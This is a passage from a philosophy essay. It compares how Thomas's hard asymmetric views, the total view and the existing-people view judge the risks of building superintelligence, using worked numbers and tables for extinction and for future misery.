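| Narrow, hard view | 0 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| Existing-people view | 0 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| Benatar | Nothing, and nearly 10^20 fewer people suffer the harm of existing | 3.2 × 10^11 |

### When building would almost certainly kill everyone

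Suppose that building superintelligence might cause extinction. If it does, the people now alive die early, at an average level of 25, and there are no future people. Existing people each gain 40 units if extinction is avoided and lose 25 if it isn't, so building is better for them only if the risk of extinction is below 62%.

When there is risk, Thomas's formula works with expected numbers of people. Suppose that the chance of survival is only one in a billion. The expected number of future people is then

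10^20 × 10^−9 = 10^11,

the same as if we forgo superintelligence. Their average welfare is still 90, because everybody who might exist would be at 90. So the part for future people is still 4 × 10^12, exactly what it was when success was certain. Existing people would almost certainly lose 25 units each, or 2 × 10^11 in total. That leaves a strength of about 3.8 × 10^12 in favour of building, and so the formula requires us to take a gamble that will almost certainly kill everyone.

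If the chance of survival is even smaller, the part for future people starts to shrink, but it never becomes negative. The formula therefore tolerates a higher risk than the total view does:

| View | Smallest chance of survival at which building beats forgoing |
|---|---|
| Existing-people view | 38% |
| Narrow, hard view | 38% |
| Total view | About 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Wide, hard view | 1 in 20 billion |

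The total view is extremely reckless here because never building superintelligence would waste almost the whole possible future. The wide, hard view is even more reckless because it doesn't count the 10^11 good lives that we lose if the gamble fails. A defender can consistently leave those lives out, since the asymmetry gives us no duty to create those people. It is much harder to accept that the reason to give future people better lives stays at full strength when those people will almost certainly never exist.

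The result is an instance of what Thomas calls Same Expected Number Totalism. On this principle, when two options have the same expected number of people, we should choose the one with the higher expected total welfare. One argument for applying it here is that the gamble seems to improve everyone's prospects. Suppose there are 10^20 possible people, and we don't know which 10^11 of them will exist if we forgo superintelligence. Each has a one-in-a-billion chance of a life at 50 if we forgo it, and the same chance of a life at 90 if we gamble.

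But this argument leaves out that with the gamble, they all exist together or not at all. Forgoing superintelligence guarantees 10^11 people with good lives, whereas the gamble almost guarantees that there will be none. Someone who, like Frick, values the survival of humanity for its own sake will find this difference decisive. Thomas could agree, since his theories cover only impartial beneficence and leave room for other values. But the verdict is very hard to believe even as a claim about beneficence. People are attracted to hard views because they don't want to sacrifice existing people to create additional happy ones, yet here a hard view requires us to sacrifice all eight billion existing people for others who will almost certainly never live.

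A natural fix is to apply the formula separately to success and extinction, and then weight each result by its probability. The part for future people would then shrink with the chance of success, and building would be required only if the chance of survival was above about 4%. But this method violates the personwise principle, on which it makes no difference how one person's possible outcomes are correlated with another's. It also brings back the problem of the coin that might land on its edge, where a tiny risk of a bad life was enough to forbid having a child. Defenders of the wide, hard view therefore need a more complicated rule for risk. The narrow, hard view avoids the problem in this example because it doesn't count the improvement from 50 to 90.

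### If superintelligence made future people miserable

Building superintelligence could also go wrong without causing extinction. For example, a few people might use it to dominate everyone else forever, and most future lives might then be bad. This misery wouldn't count on the existing-people view, but it has to count on the other views.

Suppose that nobody goes extinct, but that there is some chance that the 10^20 future people will all be at −20 instead of 90. On the wide, hard view, the reasons that concern future people are:

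| Chance of misery | Average welfare | Strength for building |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79 | 2.9 × 10^12 |
| 50% | 35 | −1.5 × 10^12 |
| 83% | −1.3 | −1.3 × 10^20 |

So this view allows far less risk of misery than of extinction. Building becomes worse than not building at a risk of about 36%, when the average falls below the 50 that people would have had without superintelligence. When the average falls below zero, the excess people begin to count, and the reason against building becomes about a hundred million times stronger.

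The total view and the narrow, hard view would still favour building superintelligence at a 50% chance of misery, if people now alive would benefit. The total view would favour it because the expected total wellbeing is still enormous. On the narrow, hard view, the possible happy lives cancel the reason against creating miserable ones, so the benefit to existing people decides the question.
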